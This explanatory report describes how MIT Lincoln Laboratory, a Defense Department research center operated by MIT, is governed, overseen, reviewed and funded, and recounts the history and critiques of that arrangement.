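# How MIT Lincoln Laboratory is governed: a Defense Department research center run by MIT

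## What Lincoln Laboratory is and how MIT runs it

MIT Lincoln Laboratory is a research laboratory in Lexington, Massachusetts, that develops military technology for the US Department of Defense (DoD). DoD pays for most of the work, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) operates the laboratory under contract. The department has called itself the Department of War since 2025, so recent documents have "DoW" where older ones have "DoD". The staff design and build prototypes of radars, satellite sensors, communications systems and software, including AI, then hand them to a military program or to a company for production.

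The laboratory had 4,516 personnel in 2024, including 2,109 professional technical staff and 447 subcontractors, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Facts 2024* (2024). Most of the main site is on Hanscom Air Force Base, miles from MIT's campus in Cambridge. Staff also work at a space surveillance complex in Westford, Massachusetts, and at the Reagan Test Site on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific.

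The laboratory is legally a federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC. An FFRDC is a research organization that a federal agency sponsors over the long term and that a university, nonprofit or company operates under contract. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* counts 42 of them, in fields from energy to tax administration. DoD sponsors ten.

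### The federal rule

The rules for FFRDCs are part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal purchasing. They were in section 35.017 for many years, and most descriptions of Lincoln still cite that number. The FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, has since rewritten the section as Subpart 35.4 in its *FAR Overhaul*. DoD contracting officers have had to use the new version since February 1, 2026, under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* (2026). A class deviation is a standing permission to depart from the codified regulation. A proposed rule covering Part 35 was open for public comment until October 19, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Revolutionary Overhaul Part Deux Hits Federal Buying* (2026).

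The rewriting left the definition almost unchanged. An FFRDC exists to meet "special long-term research or development needs" that existing government or contractor resources cannot meet as effectively. Before setting up a center, the sponsoring agency must verify that existing resources fall short in this way. It signs a sponsoring agreement that states the center's purpose and lasts at most five years. Before each renewal, the agency must review whether the need persists and whether someone else could now meet it. Within those limits, the *FAR Overhaul* text encourages long relationships, on the grounds that continuity attracts good staff and lets them learn what the sponsor needs.

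In return, an FFRDC's staff get access to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary information, and can use government facilities and deal directly with government employees. An engineer who advises the Air Force on two companies' competing radar designs may need to see both designs, and neither company would agree to that if the engineer's employer also sold radars. Most of the restrictions on an FFRDC follow from this access. The center must be free of organizational conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, and not use its privileged access to compete with the private sector. CustomsMobile's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* reproduces the older, softer wording, which described such competition as "not the Government's intent". An FFRDC also may not manufacture in quantity unless legislation authorizes it, which is why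 Lincoln's work normally stops at the prototype.

Every FFRDC's sponsoring agreement must forbid it to compete with non-FFRDCs for federal contracts, other than contracts to operate an FFRDC. Congress made an exception for three DoD centers that work mainly as research laboratories, including Lincoln. The Department of War deviation confirms that these three may answer solicitations for programs that promote research, development, demonstration or technology transfer. The ban also doesn't apply to the parent organization, so MIT's campus departments can compete for federal research money like those of any other university.

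Other organizations do similar research for DoD on different terms. The Air Force Research Laboratory is part of the government. A general commands it, and its staff are officers and federal employees, whereas Lincoln's staff work for MIT. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University is a university-affiliated research center (UARC). Like Lincoln, it is run by a university and has a long-term tie to DoD, but the FAR's FFRDC rules do not apply to it, and UARCs generally have more freedom to compete for other work. Northrop Grumman, a defense contractor, bids against rivals, manufactures what it designs and answers to shareholders.

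### The founding, and operation without a fee

MIT began doing military research on this scale during the Second World War, when the government's wartime research committee put its radar laboratory there. *In the Public Interest* (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002) describes placing the laboratory at a university as a novel idea at the time. It was called the Radiation Laboratory to disguise its purpose, and it grew to nearly 4,000 people and produced more than a hundred radar systems and devices.

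In 1949 the Air Force returned to MIT because Soviet aircraft carrying atomic bombs could reach the United States and the country had no defense against them, according to MIT News' *MIT Lincoln Laboratory is a workhorse for national security*. On July 26, 1951, the Air Force, Army and Navy signed a charter for Project Lincoln, a research program that MIT would manage at its own center where the towns of Bedford, Lincoln and Lexington meet. The project later took the name Lincoln Laboratory (Foy and Gaines, 2026, *Then and now*). Its task was to develop SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a network that would combine data from many radars in a computer fast enough for the military to respond to an attack. MIT had already built a suitable computer, Whirlwind. By 1956 the laboratory was running an experimental version of SAGE off Cape Cod with some 10 to 15 radars. Industry and DoD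 then built the operational system and deployed it across the continent.

MIT has run the laboratory since then for no fee, and the government reimburses only the costs of the work. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *2025 Impact Report* calls this arrangement "no-loss, no-gain". MIT gets no surplus to spend on campus from a larger program, and a canceled program should not create a shortfall in the university's own budget. Charging no fee also supports the laboratory's claim to objectivity, since MIT earns nothing extra by recommending a more expensive system.

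MIT gains research opportunities and standing from the laboratory rather than profit. Lincoln pays for some research on campus, opens many of its facilities to campus researchers and supports teaching. The number of joint research projects grew nearly fourfold over about 15 years, according to MIT News' *Eric Evans to step down as director of MIT Lincoln Laboratory*.

### The dispute over MIT's weapons laboratories

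MIT once had a second large military laboratory, Charles Stark Draper's Instrumentation Laboratory in Cambridge. It designed guidance systems for the Apollo moon flights and the Navy's Polaris and Poseidon nuclear missiles. During the Vietnam War, a campus dispute over both laboratories ended with MIT giving up the Instrumentation Laboratory.

The scale of MIT's military funding partly explains the controversy. *Universities*, a Time article from autumn 1969, reported that MIT had received $108 million from the Pentagon the previous year, more than any other American university. Only $17 million of that went to research on campus, nearly all of which was open. The two laboratories accounted for almost 70 percent of the $176 million that MIT spent on all research in fiscal 1969, and most of their military work was secret. Lincoln had developed a radar that could find Viet Cong fighters under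 jungle foliage.

Among the critics, radical students held that a university should have no part in research aimed at killing people. Moderate students and professors objected to the secrecy, which they thought incompatible with free inquiry, and to the scale, because talent that might have gone into housing, pollution or transportation was going into weapons. Critics also complained about control. According to Time, the laboratories were so independent that MIT's administrators had virtually no say in choosing projects.

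MIT's president, Howard Johnson, had appointed a review panel that spring. It proposed that MIT keep both laboratories but gradually shift them toward civilian problems and reduce the secret work. The laboratories would turn down "projects involving the actual development of a prototype weapons system" except in a grave national emergency. A standing committee of faculty, students and laboratory staff would advise the president on individual projects. In October the faculty voted 450 to 11 to try the plan.

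People immediately saw two weaknesses in the plan. The first was money. The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported that Johnson told the faculty he did not know whether enough civilian funding existed, and that without it MIT might have to cut its ties with the laboratories completely. The second was the difficulty of deciding which projects were acceptable. Every panel member agreed that Poseidon, by then well past basic research, did not belong in a university laboratory, but they split on vertical-takeoff aircraft. The majority thought the planes could speed travel between cities and were far from production, while the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that their main use would be to put down insurgencies abroad, according to Time.

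Draper retired over the new policy. In The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969), he defended defense research as vital and did not object to a laboratory for urban problems, as long as MIT did not tear down an existing one to make room for it. In November, protesters blocked an entrance to the Instrumentation Laboratory for three hours until several hundred police dispersed them. The following May, Johnson announced that MIT would give up the laboratory. It became an independent nonprofit on July 1, 1973 (Draper Laboratory, 1998), and is still named after its founder.

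MIT kept Lincoln. Its vice president for research, Albert Hill, explained in The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs* that Lincoln did broader development research that was "not so close to the hardware". This was a distinction of degree even in 1970, and it describes the laboratory poorly now. The 2025 Impact Report includes a reusable interceptor for shooting down drones, which weighs about six pounds, flies at up to 200 miles per hour and takes less than two hours to assemble. Lincoln's engineers took it from development to a government demonstration in one year. Although the interceptor is defensive and is a prototype that industry would have to manufacture, it probably would not have passed the 1969 panel's test except in an emergency.

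MIT later gave its critics a fuller reply, on different grounds. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a faculty committee reviewed the university's research policy. Chan and colleagues, who set out its conclusions, counted service to the nation among MIT's four basic values and called managing Lincoln a major part of that service. They also recommended that nobody do classified research on campus, that no student need a security clearance for a thesis, and that faculty who require secret material use off-campus sites such as Lincoln or Draper. On this view, Lincoln helps keep the campus open by providing a place for secret work elsewhere.

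Keeping the work off campus is a good answer to the professors of 1969 who worried about secrecy in a university, but not to those who thought a university should not develop weapons, since the work still has the same purpose. The separation also weakens MIT's own authority. In October 2005 the provost appointed a committee to examine MIT's attempts to resolve an allegation of research misconduct involving Lincoln (MIT 2006). Theodore Postol, an MIT professor, had complained about a review of a missile-defense test, and MIT's investigators could not see the classified evidence without DoD's consent. A university can promise that its research standards apply at the laboratory, but on secret projects it can't check without the sponsor's cooperation.

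People at MIT have argued about military funding again since then, though with other targets. The students who set up a protest camp there in the spring of 2024 demanded an end to research funded by Israel's defense ministry, mostly through grants to campus laboratories.

### MIT's officers and the Advisory Board

The laboratory reports to MIT's Office of the President. MIT Lincoln Laboratory lists three university officers above its director: the president, Sally Kornbluth; the provost, Anantha Chandrakasan, who is MIT's chief academic officer; and the vice president for research, Ian Waitz. The vice president for research takes part in choosing the director. When Eric Evans decided to step down as director, Waitz's predecessor, Maria Zuber, told the faculty and said she would appoint the search committee. Waitz later announced the successor. MIT's general counsel provides the laboratory's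 legal services.

Below them is the director, Melissa Choi. She has two assistant directors for research and development, one for operations, chief officers for technology, strategy and technology transfer, and a director of Washington operations. Nine technical divisions do the research. Their heads and the Director's Office form a steering committee that leads the laboratory day to day. The choice of individual projects, a major concern at MIT in 1969, is made largely through DoD, whose officials review the program each year in their own Joint Advisory Committee.

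MIT's own reviewing body is the Advisory Board. The president appoints it, it reports to the provost, and it meets twice a year to review the direction of the laboratory's programs. The 2025 Impact Report lists 14 members, and eight of them had held high office in DoD or the armed forces:

- Five were civilian officials. Deborah Lee James was Secretary of the Air Force, Paul Kaminski and Ellen Lord were under secretaries in charge of acquisition, Anita Jones was director of defense research and engineering, and John Stenbit was an assistant secretary.
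- Three were senior officers: Admiral Edmund Giambastiani, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; General Lester Lyles, a former vice chief of staff of the Air Force; and Vice Admiral David Frost, a former deputy commander of US Space Command.

Several also had posts in the defense industry. The chairman, Kent Kresa, used to run Northrop Grumman. Lyles was on the board of General Dynamics, and James was on the boards of Textron and Unisys. Lord has headed Textron Systems, and Stenbit was an executive at TRW, another defense company. The remaining members were Miriam John, a retired vice president of Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of nuclear weapons; Denis Bovin, an investment banker who once sat on the president's foreign intelligence board; Mark Epstein of the chip company Qualcomm; and two MIT insiders, Waitz himself and Daniel Hastings, who heads the aeronautics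 department. Bovin is a life member of the MIT Corporation, the university's governing body, and Epstein is a life member emeritus.

This board is well equipped to tell the provost whether a radar program is sound or whether the Air Force will want its results, but it provides only weak outside scrutiny. Every member comes from DoD, its suppliers, a weapons laboratory, the intelligence world or MIT. No member's listed post suggests a background in arms control or a reason to ask whether MIT should do a given kind of work at all. Waitz helps both to oversee the laboratory and to review it. The 1969 proposal was for a quite different body, in which students and ordinary faculty would advise on particular projects.

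The industry seats raise a narrower problem, because a company director may learn of research that bears on the company's business. Under a related rule from Congress, DoD may not fund one of its FFRDCs if a member of the center's board of directors or trustees also sits on the board of a for-profit DoD contractor, unless the center has a DoD-approved conflict-of-interest policy, according to the Department of War deviation. The rule may well not apply to Lyles and James in this role, because an advisory board is neither a board of directors nor a board of trustees.

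In the 1990s a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises DoD's leaders on science and technology, urged the department to set up an independent outside panel to review how it manages, uses and oversees FFRDCs. In the covering letter to the board's report, *The Role of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, the chairman warned that the whole concept would fail without such a panel. The panel would have examined DoD's conduct as sponsor, whereas MIT's Advisory Board looks only at the laboratory's programs.

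### The directors and their government posts

Eric Evans directed the laboratory for 18 years, from 2006 to the end of June 2024. He had joined as a member of the technical staff in 1988 and from 1999 ran the division for air and missile defense, the laboratory's original subject. MIT News credits his tenure as director with new mission areas in cybersecurity, homeland protection and biotechnology, and with smaller programs in disaster relief, climate technology, quantum information and energy. Some of this growth came from new customers, such as the Department of Homeland Security, whose needs shaped the homeland protection work. Evans also tied the laboratory more closely to MIT. In 2013 the laboratory and MIT's School of Engineering opened the Beaver Works Center, where laboratory staff and campus researchers build prototypes together. The laboratory also worked with an MIT astrophysics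 institute on the cameras for TESS, a NASA satellite that searches for planets around other stars.

For much of this time, Evans also advised the department that funded his laboratory. He joined the Defense Science Board in 2009 and became its vice chair in 2014. The board's biography, *Eric Evans* (2025), lists him as chair from 2020, but Nextgov's *MIT Lab Director Named as New Defense Science Board Chair* (2022) reported his swearing-in in February 2022. The Secretary of Defense had removed the members of DoD's advisory boards early in 2021, so the 2022 ceremony may have marked a reappointment. With either start date, he chaired the board for at least two years while running Lincoln, and he was still chair in March 2025.

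Melissa Choi succeeded him on July 1, 2024, becoming the first woman in the post. She is an applied mathematician who came to the laboratory in 1999 and has spent her whole career there, working at first on radar and sensor networks. She led the Homeland Protection and Air Traffic Control Division from 2014 to 2019 and then, as assistant director, oversaw five of the nine technical divisions. MIT's *Director, Lincoln Laboratory* adds that she was responsible for the programs sponsored by the Air Force. She too had sat on government boards. She spent six years on the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, part of that time as vice chair, and in 2023 joined a Defense Science Board subcommittee on threat reduction.

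When she was appointed director, Choi named closer work with the MIT campus as a priority, "from AI to climate to space", according to MIT News' *Melissa Choi named director of MIT Lincoln Laboratory*. Her message in the 2025 Impact Report opens instead with the 2025 National Security Strategy and its call for American leadership in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, and presents the laboratory's research as aligned with it. The second list includes AI but not climate. The difference may mean little, since these are two short texts written for different audiences, but Choi has good reason to describe the laboratory's program in its sponsors' terms because they set it.

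Laboratory staff other than directors also hold advisory posts. *Lincoln Laboratory's Pamela Evans appointed chair of Air Force Scientific Advisory Board* (Gaines, 2026) announced on December 1, 2026, that Evans, an assistant head of the laboratory's space division, would lead the board, on which Choi had served. (Pamela Evans is a different person from Eric Evans.) The board reports to the Secretary of the Air Force. It recommends technologies for the Air Force and Space Force and reviews parts of their research portfolio, which helps them decide what to fund next.

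There is a sensible case for drawing such advisers from Lincoln, since they know the classified programs and their employer has no product to sell and earns no fee. But a laboratory of 4,500 people still needs sponsors who want more of the kind of research it does. The Air Force, which Lincoln staff advise on future research, also holds MIT's contract to run the laboratory.

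## How the Defense Department approves and checks the work

The Defense Department divides control of Lincoln's work among four bodies. The office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is responsible for the laboratory as a whole, and an Air Force office manages the contract. The government office that wants a piece of research pays for and supervises it. A committee of senior defense officials reviews the whole program once a year.

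### The four government roles

The Under Secretary's office, headed by Emil Michael, is the laboratory's primary sponsor and makes the sponsoring agreement with MIT. DoD policy also requires the primary sponsor to approve all of the laboratory's projects, rank the requests by priority and assess performance each year, according to *Federal Research Centers* (2022) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Within Michael's office, Joseph Jewell, the assistant secretary for science and technology, supervises the FFRDCs, DoD's own laboratories and the UARCs. He is an aerospace engineer who taught at Purdue University until the Senate confirmed him in December 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise*.

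The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center administers the prime contract on the primary sponsor's behalf, through a division on Hanscom Air Force Base. Its contracting officer, Brian Murphy, has the legal authority to commit the government to a contract or to change one. Murphy approved MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DoW Project Sponsor Guide* (2026), which explains to government offices how to start, fund and change a project. His office checks the paperwork, the money and the terms, and leaves technical supervision to the project sponsor.

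Any federal agency can sponsor a project. The agency's program manager works out the research with the laboratory's staff and follows its progress, but cannot give the laboratory contractual orders.

The Joint Advisory Committee, or JAC, had nine members in 2025, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They included acquisition officials from the Army, Navy and Air Force and the heads of the Missile Defense Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office (which runs spy satellites) and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Michael Holthe chaired the committee while filling in as assistant secretary. Jewell now holds that post, so he has probably taken over the chair. The JAC's members are current officials, while MIT's Advisory Board consists largely of former ones. Several JAC members run organizations that buy research from Lincoln. Brigadier General Jason Bartolomei, who chaired the JAC's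 executive group, has a different interest because he commands the Air Force Research Laboratory, which could do some of the same work.

### How a project gets onto the contract

Suppose an Army office wants software that can tell small drones from birds on radar. Its staff first check whether one of Lincoln's existing projects already covers the idea, in which case they can simply pay for another task under it. If none does, they start a new project, which for unclassified work goes as follows:

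1. The Army office asks the laboratory to do the research. The laboratory can decline. If the two sides go ahead, the laboratory gives the project a four-digit number.
2. Together they write a statement of work. It describes the tasks and covers practical matters such as who may receive the results and which information needs protection.
3. They also write the Grey Book summary, a broad technical description of the project. This doubles as the long-term research plan that the sponsoring agreement requires.
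4. A government employee in the Army office signs a government technical assessment, which records agreement to the summary, the total estimated cost and the total estimated duration. The contracting officer uses it to decide whether the cost is fair and reasonable.
5. The Army office sends a funding document. The money normally comes from research appropriations, and a sponsor who wants to use any other kind must justify it in writing.
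6. The Air Force office's program, finance, contracting and legal staff review the package. The contracting officer then issues a task order, which is an order for particular work under the standing contract, with the Grey Book summary attached.

The Air Force office needs about 23 business days for this once it has a complete package, or about 25 for a classified project. Research on human subjects can take longer. The laboratory cannot begin work until the project is on contract. The process is fairly quick because the prime contract already exists and no competition is needed.

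For a classified project, the sponsor also fills in a special checklist, and the Grey Book summary that goes to the Air Force office may contain only the project number and the word "Classified". If the checklist is secret, contracting officials arrange to read it in a suitable place. The office that issues the order may therefore know little about the research, and the sponsor and the laboratory make almost all the technical judgments.

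It is less clear how the primary sponsor approves each project. GAO explained that DoD policy requires the sponsor to determine, before a project goes on contract, that the work suits the laboratory and that only this laboratory can meet the need. But the steps in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's guide include no separate form from the Under Secretary's office. The approval probably comes through the JAC's yearly review of the program, or through the Air Force office acting as the Under Secretary's agent.

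### What the contract fixes, and who can stop the work

The contract fixes a project's broad scope, cost ceiling and end date. It leaves out the statement of work because research plans change and every contract change takes weeks to process. If the Army's radar turns out to be too coarse to tell drones from birds, the program manager and the laboratory's engineers can rewrite the statement of work to try cameras instead, provided that the Grey Book summary is broad enough to include cameras. If it isn't, they need a new project. This arrangement gives both sides the "maximum technical freedom" in designing and carrying out projects that the sponsoring agreement promises. It also allows a considerable change of direction without approval from anyone outside the project, as long as the work stays within the summary.

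The sponsor controls the project mainly through money. The total estimated cost is a ceiling, and signing the technical assessment does not oblige the Army to pay all of it. The Army pays in installments and may decline to provide the next one, which ends the research. Stopping work that is already funded is more formal. The sponsor must tell the Air Force office whether the stop is temporary or permanent, which tasks it covers, and when it should take effect. The laboratory continues working until the contracting officer notifies it. It may have to negotiate an end to its subcontracts before anyone knows how much money can go back to the sponsor.

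The sponsor is entitled to the research results but not the equipment. Anything the laboratory buys or builds for the project is government property under the Air Force contract. If the Army wants to take a prototype for field tests, it needs written approval from another Air Force official, the administrative contracting officer. Other projects at Lincoln may also have a prior claim to the prototype.

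### Three recurring checks

Every year the JAC reviews the laboratory's proposed program for the next fiscal year and its five-year plan. GAO counted 636 defense projects at Lincoln in fiscal 2021, so the committee can weigh the balance between areas such as missile defense and cybersecurity but can hardly examine each project. The primary sponsor also has to keep the program within a limit on staff time. Congress caps the staff-years of technical work that DoD may use across all its FFRDCs, and the Under Secretary's office works out each center's share with the primary sponsors. The cap was 6,053 staff-years in fiscal 2021. Lincoln's share was 1,134 in both 2019 and 2021, although its number of defense projects rose by about a hundred. When demand grows faster than the cap, DoD has to choose between requests.

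The sponsoring agreement also requires a yearly evaluation by the project sponsors. The Air Force office asks each program manager to evaluate the laboratory's performance and reports the findings to the JAC or its designee. When GAO reviewed the practice in 2022, the survey covered projects that had received more than $150,000 that year. Under DoD policy, yearly assessments should address technical quality, responsiveness, value and timeliness.

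Finally, DoD must complete the five-year review of continued need before it renews the contract or the sponsoring agreement. The head of the sponsoring agency then decides whether to continue. Under the federal rules and DoD's own policy, as GAO described them, the review must examine:

- whether DoD still needs the center and how it uses it;
- whether government staff, companies, nonprofits, university-affiliated organizations or other FFRDCs could do the work, and if not, why they would be less effective;
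- how efficiently and effectively the center meets its sponsors' needs, including the quality and timeliness of its work;
- the number and dollar value of the projects assessed, the sponsors' evaluations and the results of earlier performance reviews;
- any criticisms of the center's performance, and what it did about them.

GAO's audit briefly describes one such review of Lincoln. The primary sponsor convened a panel of independent technical experts to look for companies, universities, other laboratories or other FFRDCs that were running, or could run, a comparable research program at the same level. The sponsor concluded from the panel's work that Lincoln's capabilities were uniquely comprehensive. That review supported the contract DoD awarded in 2015. DoD issued another contract to MIT on April 1, 2025, which should have required a new review, but GAO's account predates that contract.

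### Can sponsors judge work they chose?

The people who fill in the yearly evaluations also chose Lincoln and decided what it should do, so a program manager who gives a project a low grade is admitting to a poor choice. A sponsor who loses patience with the laboratory will take the next project elsewhere and drop out of the survey. Both effects probably raise the grades. The evaluations are also better at showing whether the laboratory delivered good work on time than whether the work was worth doing. Primary sponsors of six of DoD's ten FFRDCs told GAO that they struggled to measure effectiveness, partly because research may take years to have any effect. Some used the survey results as a substitute.

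Sponsors risk their own budgets, so a program manager whose radar software doesn't work has lost time and money and has good reason to notice. GAO's *Defense Science and Technology* (2018) found that project sponsors decide whether to keep working with a research center based on how well they think it has performed, which gives the center an incentive to do well. This is probably a stronger check than the survey. But it works best when sponsors can go elsewhere, and DoD justifies giving Lincoln its contract on the grounds that in important respects they can't.

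DoD awards that contract without competition. Federal rules allow this when it is needed to establish or maintain an essential research capability at an FFRDC, and the agency must justify the award in writing. Industry representatives have objected that other organizations could provide similar support. The Congressional Research Service (2026) listed competition with the private sector as an issue for Congress to consider, along with "mission creep", a center's tendency to expand beyond its original purpose.

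MIT Lincoln Laboratory defends the arrangement by citing continuity, freedom from profit and quick responses to urgent needs. DoD gives similar reasons in its written justifications for its FFRDCs. In more than half of the ten that GAO analyzed, DoD cited independence from conflicts of interest, knowledge of the sponsor's needs, quick response and technical expertise. The continuity argument is reasonable in a field like missile defense, where engineers build on decades of secret test data and on access to rival companies' designs. But it is partly circular, because a center that has never had to compete will always know its sponsor better than a newcomer.

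GAO found that every primary sponsor had looked for alternatives before awarding a contract, so the department does follow its own rules. The problem is that sponsors looked for a single organization that could meet every requirement. In six of the ten justifications, the primary sponsor acknowledged that other organizations could meet some of the requirements but not all. In the review of the Center for Naval Analyses, which advises the Navy, a contractor identified 1,645 possible alternatives and narrowed them to 21. All 21 could do good work in their own fields, but none had every competency, so the center kept its contract. The finding that Lincoln is uniquely comprehensive comes from the same kind of test, which a laboratory that has spent seventy years growing to fit its sponsors' needs will nearly always pass. The finding is a good reason not to replace Lincoln with a single successor,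 but it does not establish that all its projects belong there.

DoD could test that project by project, as its policy already requires, but it is hard to tell how thorough these tests are in practice. The primary sponsor of the Software Engineering Institute, another university-run center, asked 91 project sponsors how they had looked for alternatives. Their answers included searching the internet and contacting providers they already knew. The main documents in Lincoln's procedure cover scope, cost, duration and funding, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory does not ask the sponsor for a separate comparison with other suppliers.

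In its 2022 audit, GAO recommended that DoD require primary sponsors to give the Under Secretary's office performance information every year, and DoD agreed. The office is responsible for DoD's whole FFRDC program, but policy did not guarantee it this information, and some sponsors had resisted its requests for spending data on individual projects. This gap matters less for Lincoln, because its primary sponsor is part of the Under Secretary's office and already has the evaluations. The drawback is that the office responsible for Lincoln's five-year review also approves the results, whereas a center sponsored by the Navy or the Air Force gets a second opinion from outside its own service.

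### The 2026 review of defense research

That office recently examined the wider system that Lincoln belongs to. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a 90-day review of DoD's research organizations as part of a larger reform that made the Under Secretary the department's single chief technology officer. Jewell led the review. The office published the resulting *Defense Research Enterprise Review* on June 24, according to Bennet (2026), in *OUSW(R&E) Publishes Findings, Recommendations on DOW R&D Reform*.

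Jewell's team identified almost 90 research organizations and collected more than 200 responses to a request for data. It also took advice from an independent panel convened through the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies. DefenseScoop reported that the team visited 30 sites, including 30 percent of the FFRDCs. DoD has ten FFRDCs, so the team visited three. Press accounts of the review do not name them, so it is unclear whether Lincoln was one.

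The review concluded that the research system was "fundamentally sound" and that the evidence did not support closing or merging institutions, because most of the overlap between them came from the needs of their missions. It recommended changing how DoD funds, measures and governs them instead. The conclusion favors Lincoln, but it comes from the officials who supervise the FFRDCs and sponsor three of them. The outside panel makes it more credible, though the panel was assembled only for this review, and the Defense Science Board's task force had wanted a permanent outside body in the 1990s.

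The review was more critical of DoD's knowledge of its own research. According to Defense News, laboratories use different names for the same field, so one technical area may appear as "Human-Machine Teaming", "Autonomy and Teaming" or "AI Agent Development". This makes it hard for the Under Secretary's office to add up the AI work at DoD's laboratories or spot duplication. Its officials had wanted the project-level data in the 2022 audit for much the same purpose.

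Many of the problems were physical. The armed services' laboratory buildings are more than 45 years old on average, and the services keep diverting construction money to more urgent needs such as barracks repairs. The review's top recommendation was for Congress to set aside just under $5 billion over five years in a protected construction fund for research facilities, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon review asks Congress to fence off $5B over 5 years* (2026). The review also asked Congress to raise the limit for small construction projects, which need less approval, from $9 million to $20 million. Lincoln could benefit from both changes. Its main site is on government land, and it uses military construction money for new buildings, as GAO noted in 2018.

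The staffing problems were worst in the government's own laboratories, which lost about 14 percent of their workforce, partly through a federal hiring freeze and a program that encouraged employees to resign. Lincoln's staff work for MIT, so neither measure applied to them directly. But if the losses last, the government will have fewer scientists who could take over Lincoln's work when the next five-year review takes place.

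Another of the review's 14 recommendations urged DoD to seek authority from Congress to certify science and technology budgets. In February 2026, GAO had asked Congress for a similar arrangement, under which the Under Secretary would judge whether proposed research budgets were adequate and DoD would report the inadequate ones to Congress. The House Armed Services Committee put a certification power into its text for the fiscal 2027 defense bill before the review came out. That power would give the Under Secretary, Lincoln's primary sponsor, more influence over the laboratory and over the budgets from which the Army, Navy and Air Force pay for projects there.

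Aerospace America reported that, on the day of publication, DoD said it had not yet begun to carry out the recommendations but would do so "shortly". Jewell later told DefenseScoop that teams were working on all 14, and that the simpler policy changes could come quickly while others needed legislation. His office promised an implementation plan but gave no date.

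## How much money the laboratory receives and from whom

Lincoln Laboratory brings in nearly $1.5 billion a year, at least nine-tenths of it from DoD. MIT's revenue from sponsored work at the laboratory was $1,476.1 million in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, according to MIT's *Operating Financials*. That was 27 percent of the university's operating revenue, more than all sponsored research on campus brought in ($917.9 million) and more than three times tuition revenue after financial aid ($436.1 million).

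Lincoln alone now supplies 61 percent of MIT's sponsored research revenue. In 1969, MIT's two military laboratories together accounted for almost 70 percent of its research spending. Because the government only reimburses costs, Lincoln's revenue indicates the laboratory's size but doesn't measure how much MIT gains from it.

### What the yearly totals measure

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Impact Report* (2025) gives a slightly different total, $1.42 billion in obligations for fiscal 2025. An obligation is a legal commitment to pay, so this is apparently the money that sponsors put on contract during the year, whereas revenue is what MIT earned by doing the work. If a sponsor commits $3 million in September for a year of research, the whole sum counts as an obligation at once, but MIT earns it over the following months. The two totals also cover different months, because the laboratory's accounting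 year runs from October to September and MIT's runs from July to June.

Obligations have exceeded $1 billion every year since fiscal 2017. In fiscal 2025 they supported 893 active programs, an average of about $1.6 million each. The estimated value of all authorized programs rose by $1.06 billion that year, though sponsors need not pay the full estimates.

The laboratory passes about half of the money on to other organizations. In fiscal 2025 it issued subcontracts worth $712.7 million to businesses in every state. Massachusetts received the most, $240.4 million, followed by California with $91 million. Orders to MIT itself came to only $7.8 million, less than 1 percent of what the campus earns from sponsored research.

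### The 2015 and 2025 contracts

The Air Force awarded MIT the current contract without competition on April 1, 2025, with a value of $12,213,406,028, according to EnvZone's *MIT to Lead $12.2 Billion Contract for DoD Research and Prototyping* (2025). That figure is a ceiling, because this is an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract, which sets the terms and a maximum value in advance and lets the government order work as needed. Jamison (2025), in *MIT Books $12.2B Air Force Contract for Lincoln Lab R&D Center Operation*, reported that the Air Force would provide $400,000 at the start. Further funding arrives project by project, usually in installments, as sponsors decide to pay for research.

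The contract runs for five years, to March 2030, with an option for five more, and work may continue until 2040. The $12.2 billion ceiling probably covers only the first five years. Jamison gave March 2030 as the end date for the award. Over five years, the ceiling would allow about $2.4 billion a year, roughly 70 percent more than the obligations of fiscal 2025. Spread over ten years, it would allow only $1.2 billion a year, less than the laboratory already receives, and the Air Force would have little reason to set a ceiling below current spending.

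The previous contract was worth $3 billion when it was awarded in 2015, according to Defense Daily's *MIT Wins $3 Billion Contract To Operate Lincoln Laboratory*. Sponsors could place new orders under it until March 31, 2025, and obligations came to more than $8 billion in fiscal years 2017 to 2024 alone, so the larger 2025 award does not mean that the laboratory's funding has quadrupled. Either the $3 billion covered only the first few years or the Air Force later raised the ceiling, perhaps more than once. The laboratory describes the 2025 award as a ceiling increase over the earlier contract but does not give the old ceiling.

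The 2015 contract is also still in use. Projects that sponsors placed on it before the deadline can stay there until March 2030 and receive more money, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Non-DoD Project Sponsor Guide* (2024). The laboratory will therefore draw on both contracts for several years, so its total income will not show how quickly it is using up the new contract's ceiling.

### Sponsors and mission areas

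In 2025 the laboratory received 94 percent of its funding from DoD and 6 percent from other agencies. MIT's *Lincoln Laboratory* puts DoD's share at 90 percent. The difference is nearly $60 million a year, but the university's figure may be a round number that it seldom updates. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2024) reported 91 percent from DoD and 9 percent from other sources, so the share from outside DoD seems to have fallen recently.

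The main defense sponsors are the Air Force, Army and Navy, the Missile Defense Agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Under Secretary's office. The laboratory doesn't publish each sponsor's share, but it does break down its funding by mission area, meaning the military or civilian problem that the work addresses. The table compares the mission-area shares in the laboratory's 2024 fact book with MIT's figures for fiscal 2025.

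| Mission area | 2024 fact book | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Air, missile and maritime defense | 18% | 20% |
| Space systems | 17% | 18% |
| Communication systems | 17% | 18% |
| Advanced technology (such as electronics, lasers and quantum devices) | 11% | 10% |
| Tactical systems | 10% | 7% |
| Biotechnology and human systems | 5% | 7% |
| Cybersecurity and information sciences | 7% | 6% |
| Homeland protection | 6% | 5% |
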